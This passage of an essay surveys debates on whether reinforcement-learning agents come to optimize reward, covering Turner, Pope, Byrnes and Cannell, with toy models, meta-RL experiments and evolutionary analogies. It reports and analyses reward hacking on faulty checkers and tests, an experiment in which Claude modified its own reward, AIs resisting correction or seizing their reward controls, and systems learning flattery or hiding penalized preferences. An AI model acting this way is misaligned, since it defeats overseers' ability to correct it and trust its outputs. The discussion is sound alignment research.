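Turner's better reply to the selection argument doesn't rely on the human example. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal. Reward optimizers then have no advantage over agents that want the goal, as with the button and the lamp.

Aiming at reward regains its advantage if reward and the goal diverge during training. Suppose an honest solution earns full reward in 97 of 100 training tasks, but in the other 3 a faulty checker rejects honest solutions and accepts a trick. An agent that aims at the task scores 97, and an agent that aims at reward can score 100. One of Turner's critics argued in the comments that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions by their expected reward tends to do better than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour it over time. Errors in the reward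 signal (a specification gap) can therefore shrink the reward gap.

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to investigate when training produces reward-seekers. The model divides a system's attempts at a task into those that reason about the grader and those that work directly on the task, and training favours whichever kind gets more reward. In a simplified version with invented numbers, attempts that reason about the grader start at 1 per cent of the total and succeed 60 per cent of the time, while direct attempts succeed 40 per cent of the time. Each round of training multiplies the odds of reasoning about the grader by 60/40, so after twelve rounds more than half of all attempts reason about the grader. If direct attempts become equally successful after four rounds, their rivals' share stays at about 5 per cent.

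In the model, the direct approach can catch up because it gets most of the practice at first. Training on more varied tasks makes this less likely if reasoning about the grader works better on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills do. Skill at mazes helps mainly with mazes, but a habit of working out what the grader will reward may help on every task. Turner raised this possibility in 2022, using mazes and sonnets as examples.

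Nobody has yet tested the model against real training runs, and it rests on assumptions that *Physics of RL* calls unrealistic. One commenter objected that it ignores the drawbacks of reward-seeking, which may outweigh its benefits if the system needs the ordinary skill for each task anyway. A system could also earn full reward by memorizing good actions without thinking about reward, although researchers have seen reward-seeking reasoning emerge in practice. The model doesn't show how often reward-seeking arises, but it does show what researchers would have to measure to estimate that, which the fitness example can't do.

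### The limits Turner set

In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to "the model-free policy gradient setting", which includes REINFORCE and PPO, a method developers have often used on language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) explains that model-free methods learn a direct link from what the agent perceives to what it does, while model-based methods learn what each action leads to and use this knowledge to plan.

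The restriction makes the human evidence harder to use, because people plan, especially when a decision is important. A person who refuses heroin after imagining the consequences is not a model-free learner. Such refusals count as evidence only if Turner's claim extends beyond the setting in his note, and he suspects that its main lessons apply more widely. He makes an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly plans to maximize total reward. He accepts that AIXI would kill everyone and then wirehead forever, but doubts that real systems will come to resemble it.

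Turner also admits that some people value reward for itself. He calls them the strongest remaining evidence that a trained agent could do the same, since humans probably learn by reinforcement in the relevant way. He thinks many more people value reward weakly, and he expects the same of capable AI, because other values would form first and remain stronger. He suspects that most people would choose the pleasure of a pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they badly needed the calories. By his own test, people may therefore prefer reward when little is at stake. He doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's prediction errors, so this example is only suggestive.

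In the 2025 essay he withdrew an argument about timing. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to arise early in training to become a system's main goal, and that an untrained system has no concept of reward. This fits people, who come to value their friends long before they hear of a reward system in the brain. But a language model's pretraining text includes discussions of reward and of AI systems that pursue it, so reinforcement learning can strengthen such thoughts from the start. The human reward gap may partly depend on people not knowing about reward when they begin to form values.

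Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce them spontaneously. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to modify its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence about tampering under those conditions, but Turner acknowledges that no experiment has tested whether models choose ordinary actions *because* they maximize reward.

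He also denies that reward hacking shows he was wrong. A model that writes the expected test answers into its program has found an unintended way to pass, but the reward number itself may not be its goal. A commenter replied that this distinction hardly matters unless a system gets the chance to overwrite the number. The commenter has a point about current use, since many systems receive no reward after training, but that point would no longer hold if developers let systems keep learning from reward while in use.

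### When a model-free method trains a planner

In October 2024 a reader asked other researchers for proofs or experiments showing which learning algorithms produce agents that optimize reward. The most detailed reply was that knowing the training algorithm isn't enough to tell whether an agent will optimize reward, because the trained system can contain another learning algorithm.

The reply described a choice between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. REINFORCE trains a simple network that receives no input to choose the left lever. If the experimenter stops training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps choosing the left one. A *recurrent* network, which keeps a memory of recent events, can do better if it also sees its past rewards and trains on many such switches. After a new switch, it chooses the wrong lever a few times and then changes, even though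 its parameters are frozen.

Such a network has learned how many failures to accept before trying the other lever. Suppose the good lever pays 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have just swapped. A failure is four times as likely after a swap as before, so each one multiplies the odds of a swap by 4. Five failures in a row raise the odds from 1:999 to 1,024:999, and the network should now try the other lever.

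Experiments had shown this kind of learning years earlier. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained recurrent networks with a model-free method, giving them their previous action and reward as input. They then froze the parameters and tested the networks on new problems. On one set of lever problems, the networks did better than two standard algorithms, though not as well as the theoretically optimal method. Without the reward input, they did no better than chance.

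In another of their experiments, a network chose among eleven levers five times. One of the first ten gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount showed which lever gave 5. The network learned to pull the eleventh lever first, giving up some immediate reward, and then to pull the best one four times. This strategy earns about 20.6 on average, compared with about 11 for a strategy that tries the other levers one by one until it finds the best one.

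Wang and colleagues also gave the network a test that neuroscientists use to distinguish habit from planning. The network first chooses action A, which usually leads to room 1 but sometimes to room 2, or action B, which does the reverse. One room usually gives a reward, and which room that is changes between rounds. Suppose the network chooses A but ends up in room 2 and gets a reward. A model-free learner repeats A because A came before the reward, while a planner switches to B because B is more likely to lead to room 2.

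| After choosing action A | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual room, reward | Repeats A | Repeats A |
| Unusual room, reward | Repeats A | Switches to B |
| Usual room, no reward | Switches to B | Switches to B |
| Unusual room, no reward | Switches to B | Repeats A |

The network's choices followed the planner's pattern, although it was trained with a model-free method. The researchers warn that other interpretations are possible, since a pattern of choices isn't direct evidence of a plan. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016) used a slow reinforcement learning algorithm to train a network that ran a fast one internally. On new small-scale problems, the network performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms with guarantees of optimal performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* cites further work in which processes resembling planning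 emerged from model-free training.

Given these results, a developer can't rely on Turner's 2023 note to conclude that a system won't pursue reward merely because its training method was model-free. But the networks don't meet his definition of a reward optimizer, because they had no task apart from getting reward and so never had to choose between reward and something else they had learned to pursue.

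The rewarded lever kept changing during training, so a network had to track reward to succeed, whereas the CoinRun agent could succeed without tracking reward because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Varied training may therefore favour reward-seeking, as the toy model also predicts, especially when the learner can see or infer its reward. Language models usually don't see a numerical reward while they work on a task, so they would have to infer what the grader wants.

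The same reply used human evolution against Turner. Natural selection doesn't plan or model its environment, yet it produced people who plan how to win a game of Go, so a method that doesn't plan can produce a planner. This is another valid use of the fitness comparison as a counterexample, but it also doesn't show how often such methods produce planners.

### Whether people maximize reward badly

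In the 2024 discussion, a researcher who had studied dopamine and decision-making thought instead that people do try to maximize reward but are bad at it. He accepted that people sacrifice their lives for others and usually say they would refuse the experience machine. His explanation was that people imagine a few striking outcomes and roughly average the reward they expect from each, and the thought of abandoning their family is so vivid and painful that it outweighs the many pleasures the machine would provide. He thought a smarter and more rational person would come closer to maximizing reward, and so would a smarter AI.

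Another participant answered that some very rational people choose what they hold most dear over reward when the two conflict. Even if intelligent people were slightly more inclined to pursue reward, that wouldn't make reward everyone's real goal, just as a slight preference for classical music among intelligent people wouldn't make classical music the goal of musical taste.

The idea that people try to maximize reward but do it badly is hard to test, because almost any refusal of reward can count as a miscalculation. It would gain support if people moved towards reward as they learned more and reflected for longer. The hunger strikers had weeks to reconsider and did not change course, which is some evidence against it. Its proponent said he didn't know how to test it. He also conceded that an AI would have to plan carefully before it could wirehead safely, and that its other motivations,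 such as any concern for people, would influence it in the meantime.

### Reassurance and warning

Turner concluded from the reward gap in 2022 that wireheading had never been a likely problem for systems trained by reinforcement learning, unless someone could explain how thoughts about obtaining reward would come to dominate their decisions. He advised developers to stop searching for a reward that would be safe to maximize and instead consider what habits of thought each reward would build.

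The same gap is also a reason for concern, because even a perfect training signal doesn't determine what the AI will want. Turner has named Yudkowsky's 2022 list as an example of forecasting disaster from reward optimization, but in point 16 of that list Yudkowsky argues that an AI won't go on pursuing its loss function, which is close to Turner's own claim. They disagree mainly about how well developers can predict and shape the values that form instead.

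If an AI wanted its reward above all else, developers would at least know its goal. Commenters on Turner's 2025 essay pointed out that inner alignment in the traditional sense would then be less of a problem, while protecting the reward mechanism from the AI would matter more. If the AI wants something else, it may leave the mechanism alone, but developers have to find out what it wants.

The argument about the trash collector also implies that the AI would have a reason to resist correction. It avoids the button because an update would change what it cares about, which is exactly what a developer who uses the button to correct it is trying to do. Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes in a footnote, thinks the AI would probably want to control the button so that nobody could change its values in a way it wouldn't endorse. He calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. The monk who refuses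 narcotics would presumably also refuse a pill that made him indifferent to other people. His refusal is admirable because his values are good, but the same resistance in an AI with faulty values would prevent developers from fixing them.

In a comment on *Physics of RL*, a reader imagines someone who wants to be healthier and trains a powerful AI on a reward calculated from heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The AI might seize control of its reward and set it to infinity. It might instead never touch the reward number, but force its user to exercise forever and stop anyone from turning the AI off. The intended result is an AI that suggests exercise routines and offers encouragement. People who refuse to wirehead are evidence only against the first result, because someone can refuse an electrode and still do great harm in pursuit of something else.

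## The proposal to compare AI training with a human lifetime instead of with evolution

People who refuse an electrode got their values during their own lives, from experiences that their brains rewarded. In 2022 Quintin Pope argued that most of the evidence humans offer about AI should come from this process, and very little from evolution. Steven Byrnes had argued a year earlier that engineers would build advanced AI in a way that resembles lifetime learning more than natural selection. Pope finds the lifetime comparison reassuring, but Byrnes mostly doesn't.

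### Screening off evolution

Pope asks how a trained system's values relate to the signal that trained it, and he separates two kinds of human evidence. One compares genetic fitness with what people value. The other compares a particular person's learning process, reward circuits and surroundings with what that person values. Since natural selection influences values only through the learning process and the circuits, Pope argues that anyone who knows these, along with the surroundings, gains nothing by also knowing about selection. In the language of probability, they *screen off* selection:

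P(*V* | *L*, *R*, *E*, *S*) = P(*V* | *L*, *R*, *E*)

Here *V* is the person's values, *L* the learning process, *R* the reward circuits, *E* the environment and *S* the history of selection that produced *L* and *R*. Suppose a laboratory could assemble a newborn with exactly the same brain as an ordinary baby, and both grew up in equally good homes. The two children should end up no more different than identical twins do, even though selection produced the reward circuits of only one of them.

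Comparing AI training with a human lifetime only helps someone who knows the brain's reward circuits, and nobody has a full description of them. Natural selection is still useful for guessing what they reward. For example, a biologist who knew only that ancestral humans often ran short of energy could guess that sugar tastes good.

The equation also doesn't reduce the fitness gap. The child from the laboratory would grow up in a world with contraception and would probably use it. To explain this, we have to explain why the circuits reward sex whether or not it leads to conception, and that depends on how selection shaped them. Screening off therefore isolates the reward gap but leaves the specification gap unexplained.

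### Pope's five reasons

Pope prefers the lifetime comparison mainly because a human lifetime resembles AI training more closely than evolution does. Gradient descent changes the network directly, as lifetime learning changes the brain directly, whereas natural selection changes the brain only through genes. The genome is also tiny compared with a brain or a large neural network, and experience with neural networks suggests that size strongly affects how a system learns.

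In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope added that brains and language models learn from similar mixtures of signals. In his account, a brain learns mostly by predicting its next sensory inputs, and a smaller amount of reward learning steers the result. Language models likewise learn mostly by predicting text, and developers then apply a little reinforcement learning.

He also points out that there are billions of people, each with a slightly different brain and upbringing, but only one human species. This advantage is smaller than it sounds because people are so alike. If *n* cases resemble one another with a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about the general pattern as

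*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With 8 billion people and a correlation of only 0.1, that comes to about ten. Pope accepts that people cover a tiny region of the possible minds, but replies that a single evolutionary history covers an even smaller one. Ten cases are still better than one.

Lifetime learning is also easier to study than evolution. Researchers can observe children and run experiments on learning today, whereas nobody knows exactly which pressures made human ancestors intelligent or shaped their rewards.

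Pope's last reason is that no ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness. So none of them could have valued it more than others did, and selection acts only on such differences. Children easily form concepts of the things people do value, such as food.

This point also weakens the evidence that Pope prefers, since children likewise form values before they have any concept of brain reward.

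At the end of his 2022 argument Pope gave rough weights to the evidence about how learned values relate to training:

| Source of evidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| Human learning and the values it produces | about 60% |
| Evolution and human values | about 4% |
| Everything else, including economics, politics, microbial ecology, game theory and machine-learning results | about 36% |

He called these weights "not very deeply considered". He later added that he had moved a lot of weight towards current results in machine learning after learning more deep learning theory. In a footnote to his 2023 essay, he wrote that being more informative than evolution is a very low bar. So he claims only that the lifetime comparison is the better of the two analogies, and he doesn't think either should outweigh direct study of AI systems.

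In a separate discussion, a defender of the lifetime comparison offered evidence that doesn't depend on resemblance, namely that ideas from the brain have led to successful machine learning methods. Convolutional networks, which process images, borrowed from the visual system, and experience replay, in which an agent learns repeatedly from stored memories, resembles the work of the hippocampus. He knew of no comparable success from thinking about evolution. Another participant replied that the comparison with evolution may be more useful for predicting general facts than for suggesting designs. For example, almost every organism can be poisoned by some chemical, and almost every neural network can be fooled by some specially constructed input.

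### Sudden gains in ability

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope extends his criticism to Soares's "sharp left turn". He accepts that human abilities grew explosively by evolutionary standards but attributes this to culture. In most species, everything an animal learns disappears when it dies, and only genetic changes carry over, but humans began to pass on some of what they had learned.

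His estimate of the difference assumes that the brain updates twice per second and that a generation lasts twenty years. Each person's brain would then update about 1.2 billion times per generation, while selection acts once. Even if only one update in 10,000 were passed on to the next generation, culture would have moved about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. The brain's learning was already powerful, and culture kept most of its results from being lost.

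AI developers don't waste effort on this scale. They spend most of their computing power on one large training run, not on millions of small ones whose results they delete. For an AI to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, Pope argues, its developers would have to

- build a learner inside the training process whose own training signal leaves out what people want,
- give it about a billion times more optimization than the outer process gets, and
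- let it run without supervision.

He compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other manufacturers learn nothing about their own cars from that.

Pope doesn't rule out very fast progress, which he thinks could come from AI systems doing AI research or from AI systems collecting or refining their own training data. He considers the second route riskier because a system's values depend heavily on its training data, and repeated rounds of collecting or refining data could move those values away from human ones. But he argues that developers can study both routes in existing systems.

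A reader of the essay later asked whether models that write out long chains of reasoning already meet the three conditions. Another reader saw two differences. Developers can adjust a model in response to the content of its reasoning, whereas natural selection can't encode what an animal saw in its offspring's genes. The model also keeps what it has learned about human values from one problem to the next, whereas every baby has to start learning again. That reader expected the first difference to shrink if developers let models reason in something other than human language.

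The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputed the essay in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). In his view, the inner learner would only have to be better than the outer process at whatever matters to cause trouble. He sees no reason why it would have to be deliberate or a billion times stronger. He also thinks that supervision can fail. Selection does supervise human culture, since celibate religious orders have stayed small, but this check has become less effective as culture has sped up, and many more people now live in cultures with very few children.

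Mowshowitz also argues that evolution must be *some* evidence about AI. If human abilities had grown slowly over millions of years, and people deliberately pursued genetic fitness, everyone would have counted this as good news, so the opposite result should be at least slightly bad news.

Pope replies that the human case was almost certain whether or not optimization generally produces sudden jumps in which good behaviour fails to keep up, because two-level optimization followed by culture would have produced it anyway. Suppose someone gives even odds to the idea that optimization generally produces such jumps. If the human case was certain under this idea and half as likely without it, observing humans should raise the probability from 50 to 67 per cent. If it was almost certain either way, as Pope thinks, the probability should stay at 50 per cent.

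Mowshowitz accepted that a result is not evidence if it was bound to happen, but he doubted that this one was. If it was, he thought the discussion should turn to whatever made it certain.

In the same exchange, Pope addresses the gap in values. He argues, as he did about ice cream, that people today are fresh training runs on modern data, so it isn't surprising that they behave differently from their ancestors. Mowshowitz asks why that should comfort anybody. If the outcome depends entirely on each run's data and conditions, and developers keep training more capable systems on new data with new techniques, each run is another chance for something to go wrong.

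Pope answered that a system's values have nowhere else to come from, and that the training data and conditions, once fixed, screen off the programmers too. This is correct, and it shows the limits of the screening-off argument. The programmers' choices clearly still matter, because they affect the system through its training, as selection affects people by shaping their reward circuits.

### Byrnes's designer

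Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* is mainly a prediction about engineering. He expects at least one of three things to be false of AGI: that an automated search finds its inner algorithm, that the search does the real design work while people watch without understanding, and that the resulting algorithm is intelligent without further help from the search.

Inventors who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics instead of simulating generations of random body plans and keeping the best fliers. Byrnes expects engineers to approach intelligence the same way, by working out how learning operates and writing a learning algorithm themselves. Automated search is a good way to find algorithms that need little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms,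 by contrast, need a lot of compute to run but follow fairly simple principles.

He writes that he has "no idea" which route would make safe AGI easier to develop. In his scenario, the engineers build something like the brain's learning system, largely ignore the circuits that calculate its rewards, and write their own reward function. They begin with "whatever is easy and obvious" and continue by trial and error.

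In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes imagines this from the designer's point of view. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and chooses their rewards, each for a sensible reason. Injury hurts, sweet food is pleasant when they are hungry, and exploring new places is enjoyable. She tests some groups in Africa, adjusts the design, and leaves, then returns in 2025.

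The rewards still work, since people still like sweet food and sex, but much of what people do with them would surprise her. Byrnes's examples fall under different gaps:

| What surprises Ev | Probable gap |
|---|---|
| People eat ice cream, take fentanyl and explore imaginary worlds in video games without leaving the house | Specification |
| People take hormonal birth control | Specification |
| People take Ozempic because they dislike how hungry they get | Reward |
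| People care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo | Reward, or none if it brings enough approval or comfort |

The drug Ozempic reduces appetite. People who take it to become healthier are altering a drive that Ev gave them, and may also come closer to what she wanted. If so, their reward gap would partly cancel her mistake about food, as it did for the man who followed his doctor's advice about salt.

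The story uses the lifetime comparison as a warning. Unlike natural selection, Ev can be surprised, and so can developers. She wrote every reward and knew exactly how the learning algorithm worked, but she still couldn't foresee what people would want once they had invented things she had never thought of.

Byrnes also distinguishes one lifetime from many. He doesn't want cocaine, and he thinks any theory of reinforcement learning that predicts he must want it is wrong. Yet given enough time and technology, culture often drifts towards things that trigger reward more directly, such as television, social media and drugs. Pope's point about fresh training runs suggests one way this could happen. A woman who prefers her garden to video games keeps her preference, but her grandchildren form theirs in a house that already has the games. The refusals that Turner relies on are therefore much weaker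 evidence about a series of learners that each start again under new conditions than about a single learner with settled values.

Byrnes thinks technology has so far been less successful at triggering the social instincts, which he believes are the source of people's most cherished values. Those values still centre on other people, but he worries that artificial companions could change this. He notes that Character.ai, a company that offers them, claimed to be handling 20,000 queries per second. An AI with similar social instincts might fail in the same way.

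One objection is that Ev was careless and many of her surprises were predictable. Byrnes hopes that developers will do better, but he expects some to choose rewards badly, and he thinks some researchers already propose bad ones. He also points out that such surprises look more predictable in hindsight.

A stronger objection is that Ev left for 100,000 years, whereas developers can test a system before release, supervise it afterwards, examine its internal workings and correct it. Byrnes doubts that testing alone will give much confidence, since long experience of human behaviour hasn't enabled us to predict what humanity will be like in the distant future. He takes supervision more seriously.

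In Byrnes's summary, the researcher Beren Millidge thinks supervision has a natural advantage because people usually know what they want before they know how to get it. Byrnes's example is that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one. An AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to inventions nobody has made yet, and could ask when it was unsure.

Byrnes replies that this assumes the AI will still want to obey or help as its ideas and options change, and that people will stay closely involved in its discoveries, as they were with the language models of early 2025, when he wrote. He thinks that an AI able to judge and build on its own ideas for long periods could outpace its supervisors. On this point, the lifetime comparison fits a closely supervised system, which resembles a child whose parents are at home, better than one that works alone for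 long periods, which resembles Ev's humans.

### From past rewards to good values

Pope is optimistic because he thinks people's values have a lot in common with the experiences they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, or one in which dogs suffer. Pope thinks this would remain true if the person became extremely powerful, although it depends on the person, and many people would harm themselves by reckless self-modification.

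He acknowledges that people in a new environment often predictably fail to maximize reward, because they continue to act on values they formed in the old one. His example is a button that would give someone the greatest possible reward but kill a family member they love. Most people wouldn't press it, and he considers this a misalignment between what they value and what would maximize their reward.

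Pope doesn't think this is bad news. He argues that if learned values always followed the reward signal into new environments, any sufficiently powerful AI would probably wirehead itself as soon as it could. A participant in the discussion went further and said misalignment with brain reward is good, because human care for other people came from it.

Pope wrote in another discussion that human values come from an inner alignment failure. Since only humans have human values, he argued, no other process is known to have produced them. He concluded that researchers should not only try to prevent inner alignment failures but also ask how to bring about one that leads to values compatible with ours.

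One reader objected that the process had happened to produce human values without aiming at them. A gun that has fired one bullet can fire a second, he wrote, but "I won't expect the second bullet to hit the first." The same process also gave torturers their values. Pope's remark shows that a learner can depart from its reward and still turn out well, but not that the next learner will.

Someone who had worked on the theory with Pope replied that they wanted to understand how people form values and reproduce the part of the process that matters, rather than hope to get lucky a second time. On their theory, a person's values come from many fairly simple brain circuits that learned to favor different things and now, in effect, bargain with one another. The result should survive small changes. For example, if someone had grown up with the rewards for spiders and small fluffy animals swapped,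 the two versions of that person could still agree to leave room in the galaxy for both.

On AXRP, Pope explained why he would copy the process that forms human values rather than the values themselves, using the example of copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly than a second painter could, but if the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint turns out to matter, only the second painting has any of it. He worries most about the parts of human values that nobody has thought to specify, and he expects an AI to acquire more of them if it forms its values as people do.

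This argument works only if the rewards are right, or at least similar enough. A critic pointed out that the example of the dogs works only because human reward circuits already encourage something like compassion. Those circuits hardly change from one generation to the next, but developers would have to find suitable rewards for an AI. The critic thought this search would look much more like evolution than like learning. The fitness comparison is therefore still relevant, because the reward gap describes what learning does with a given reward, and somebody still has to supply that reward.

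Pope answered that people born blind grow up with ordinary human values, even though they never receive the rewards that depend on sight and their brains use the visual cortex for other purposes. Evolution probably couldn't have prepared the brain for this, since blindness was such a severe disadvantage. He concluded that the formation of values can't be very sensitive to the exact rewards. Strengthening the reward for time spent with dogs would produce someone who likes dogs a little more, not someone who wants to fill the universe with tiny dog faces. Humans also develop compassion even though reward circuits can't detect it and can only crudely reward the actions it probably caused.

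The example of blindness supports a weaker conclusion than Pope draws from it. A blind child still has the rewards that come from company, comfort and approval, and these are probably the ones that matter most for caring about others. Another participant in the same discussion mentioned sociopaths, whose reward circuits may differ from other people's and who can develop very different values after a similar upbringing. So although human values seem to survive the loss of a sense, they may not survive the loss of social rewards. Nobody has managed to write down what those rewards are, and Byrnes presents his own account of how they work as a sketch.

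Developers could avoid writing down the human reward circuits. Pope suggests learning a reward function from human judgements, training on those judgements directly, or starting from a language model that has already learned a great deal about people. Each method replaces the circuits with a substitute that can be wrong.

Suppose that a company rewards its system whenever users approve of an answer. If the system learns as people do, it will come to value users who approve of its answers, and by the reasoning about the dogs, a far more powerful version wouldn't want a future without them. Wanting such users to exist is a much weaker desire than wanting what is good for them. The system would prefer flattery to the truth even though the regularity that Pope describes had held perfectly.

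Some examples from lifetime learning also support the pessimists. One of Pope's critics described a gay man who grows up among people hostile to him. After a few very bad reactions, he presents himself as heterosexual until he has the means to leave. Punishment changes his behavior but not his desires. The critic called this an inner misalignment, but "specification gap" describes it better. The community can punish him but doesn't control his reward circuits, which reward something other than what the community demands. A developer who penalizes a system for showing an unwanted preference could similarly teach it to hide the preference.

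People also disagree about whether human departures from reward are failures. One of Pope's readers objected that nothing ever aimed at making people maximize brain reward. Selection kept whichever reward signals led to the most offspring, given how people actually responded to them. If people tend to resist a certain pleasure, selection can make that pleasure stronger until the pleasure and the resistance together lead to more offspring.

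This agrees with Singh and colleagues' result that the best reward depends on the learner, and it affects how far the human evidence applies to AI. Selection tuned the human reward and learner to fit each other under particular conditions, so the two gaps could partly cancel in those conditions. Developers who adjust a reward until a system behaves well are also tuning the combination, so a good test result doesn't show that the reward is right or that the system has adopted it. The two gaps may stop cancelling when conditions change.

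### Selective breeding

A January 2026 proposal compares AI training with selective breeding, in which, unlike in a human lifetime, somebody chooses what succeeds. Breeders also control where the animals live, as developers control which texts and tasks a model trains on. People can't choose their own reward circuits, which sometimes reward cruelty, lying and theft. Parents have to work against these rewards, whereas developers can choose not to reward such behaviour. The proponent thinks AI systems could therefore turn out better than people.

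| | Natural selection | A human lifetime | Selective breeding | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Connections in the brain | Genes | The network's parameters |
| How often | Once a generation | Continually | Once a generation | After each batch of examples |
| Who chooses what succeeds | Nobody | Nobody, since genes largely fix it | The breeder | The developers |
| Who chooses the surroundings | Nobody | Parents and others, in part | The breeder | The developers |

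Dogs are the proponent's main example. After about ten thousand years with people, they respond to human faces with a surge of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, and they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. It would be odd to call dogs a failure because they don't try to maximize their genetic fitness in every possible environment. The proponent thinks Yudkowsky and Soares judge people by this standard, and compares this to criticizing a language model for not wanting to maximize its reward signal.

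The comparison with breeding matches genetic fitness with the training signal, as the first mapping does, and that match is sound. It also improves on the first mapping because it includes a person with an intention. The number of puppies a dog leaves depends on the breeder's choices, so the dog's fitness corresponds to reward. The breeder's hopes for the dog are separate from its fitness, and a breeder would be disappointed by a dog that bites children but not by one that has no interest in how many puppies it leaves.

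The criticism applies to point 16 of Yudkowsky's list, which concerns an AI's loss function, but not to the later comparison in the book's online supplement, where fitness stands for friendliness towards people. The concern there is that an AI might not want what its makers want, and a reply about reward doesn't address that.

Even the dog example is only partly reassuring, because affection that works well in a pet could be disastrous in something that can redesign its owners. The proponent imagines that dogs bred to superhuman intelligence might create ideal owners who play with them and love them more than any human could, and might neglect, alter or kill real people in the process. The proponent adds that a breeder would have time to correct this by breeding for better goals along with intelligence.

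The comparison with breeding also misses the speed and precision of gradient descent. A breeder waits for a useful mutation or combination of genes to appear, whereas gradient descent adjusts each parameter in response to the training examples. A dog's genome also has no representation of what people would like in a companion, but a language model can describe this at length. A human brain is more like a language model in both respects. However, the proponent notes that before further training, a model can play a hostile character even if it has memorized its developers' principles.

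The proponent also overstates developers' control over what they reward by calling it complete. Developers control the code, but for anything a program can't check, they rely on human raters or on another network that imitates the raters. In the proponent's own example, models trained to be kind to distressed users sometimes confirm their delusions, because the models also learn to keep users happy.

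Some behaviour of language models has no good parallel in dogs or children. Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect they call *emergent misalignment*, and that a little further training can reverse the change. People's characters rarely change so much after a few recent rewards. The proponent suspects that the difference comes from how gradient descent changes a network, and concludes that none of the analogies can replace studying the models themselves.

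## The claim that evolution succeeded because humans are numerous

Writers on both sides of these disputes usually accept that humans fall short of maximizing genetic fitness. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and machine learning, thinks they have misread the result. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he judges natural selection by how many copies of human genes exist. On that measure the rise of human intelligence was an enormous success, which he takes as a reason for optimism about AI.

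### Counting copies

Cannell gives a typical great ape species a score of 1 and humans a score more than four orders of magnitude higher, or above 10,000. He doesn't give the headcounts behind these scores. The United Nations put the world's population at about 8.2 billion in 2024, so the claim holds if a typical great ape species has fewer than 820,000 members. Chimpanzees and western gorillas, the most numerous of the other great apes, number a few hundred thousand each at most, and fewer than a thousand Tapanuli orangutans survive. Humans therefore outnumber every other great ape species by at least 20,000 to one. This ratio is somewhat inflated because people have reduced the other apes' numbers by hunting them and clearing their forests.

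Other ways of counting give other results. One commenter on Cannell's essay prefers total body mass, and only cattle do better than humans on that measure. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* points out that bacteria or trees arguably outweigh humans if all life is included.

Cannell counts only extinction, or something close to it, as failure. He argues that if intelligent species tended to lose interest in reproducing, we should find the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants, and we don't. But we would also find no such ruins if intelligence like ours had evolved only once. He concedes that our own survival is also weak evidence, because if we had died out, nobody would be here to discuss it.

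He accuses Nate Soares of criticizing a detail of the design when only the result matters. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he thinks drives such as hunger work better than explicit calculation in a brain with limited computing power. Singh and colleagues' simulations support this, since their agents did much better when rewarded for something other than fitness.

The main objection in the comments is that natural selection favours genes that become more common *relative to* their rivals, not genes that become more numerous, and the two can conflict. Suppose that carriers of a gene always leave 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but that the gene lowers everyone's fertility as it spreads, by 20 per cent once everyone has it. The odds of carrying the gene rise by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so it goes from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 97 generations. By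 then each individual leaves about 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as many offspring as before, so a population that used to replace itself shrinks by 12 per cent a generation, even though selection has favoured the gene throughout.

Cannell replies that selection also acts on groups and species, and that this favours defences against such genes. His critic answers that nearly all the selection that shaped humans happened within populations. If so, the human population of 8.2 billion is irrelevant, because shares within a population always add up to 100 per cent. On this measure a species can't do well or badly as a whole, and only some of its genes can gain on others. A couple who stop at one child when they could have had five are losing share however many people there are.

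### What people would refuse

*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (Soares, 2022), published a year before Cannell's essay, distinguishes two claims that people tend to confuse. The first is that humans regularly trade fitness for other things. The second is that an AI whose goals included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness would not create a good future. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* later restated the second claim in terms of friendliness.

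For the first, he imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that leads you to safe places with plenty of food by calculation alone, and does it better. If you worry that potential partners would find you dull, the offer includes adjusting your attractiveness to compensate. A person who cared only about fitness would accept. In a harsher version, someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build a thing that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. For a fitness maximizer this would be close to the best offer imaginable, but most people would be horrified.

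These offers are hypothetical, like the experience machine, and have the same weaknesses as evidence. Soares also admits that no small change to human psychology is likely to increase fitness dramatically, since selection would probably have produced it already. But the offers separate fitness from the things that usually accompany it.

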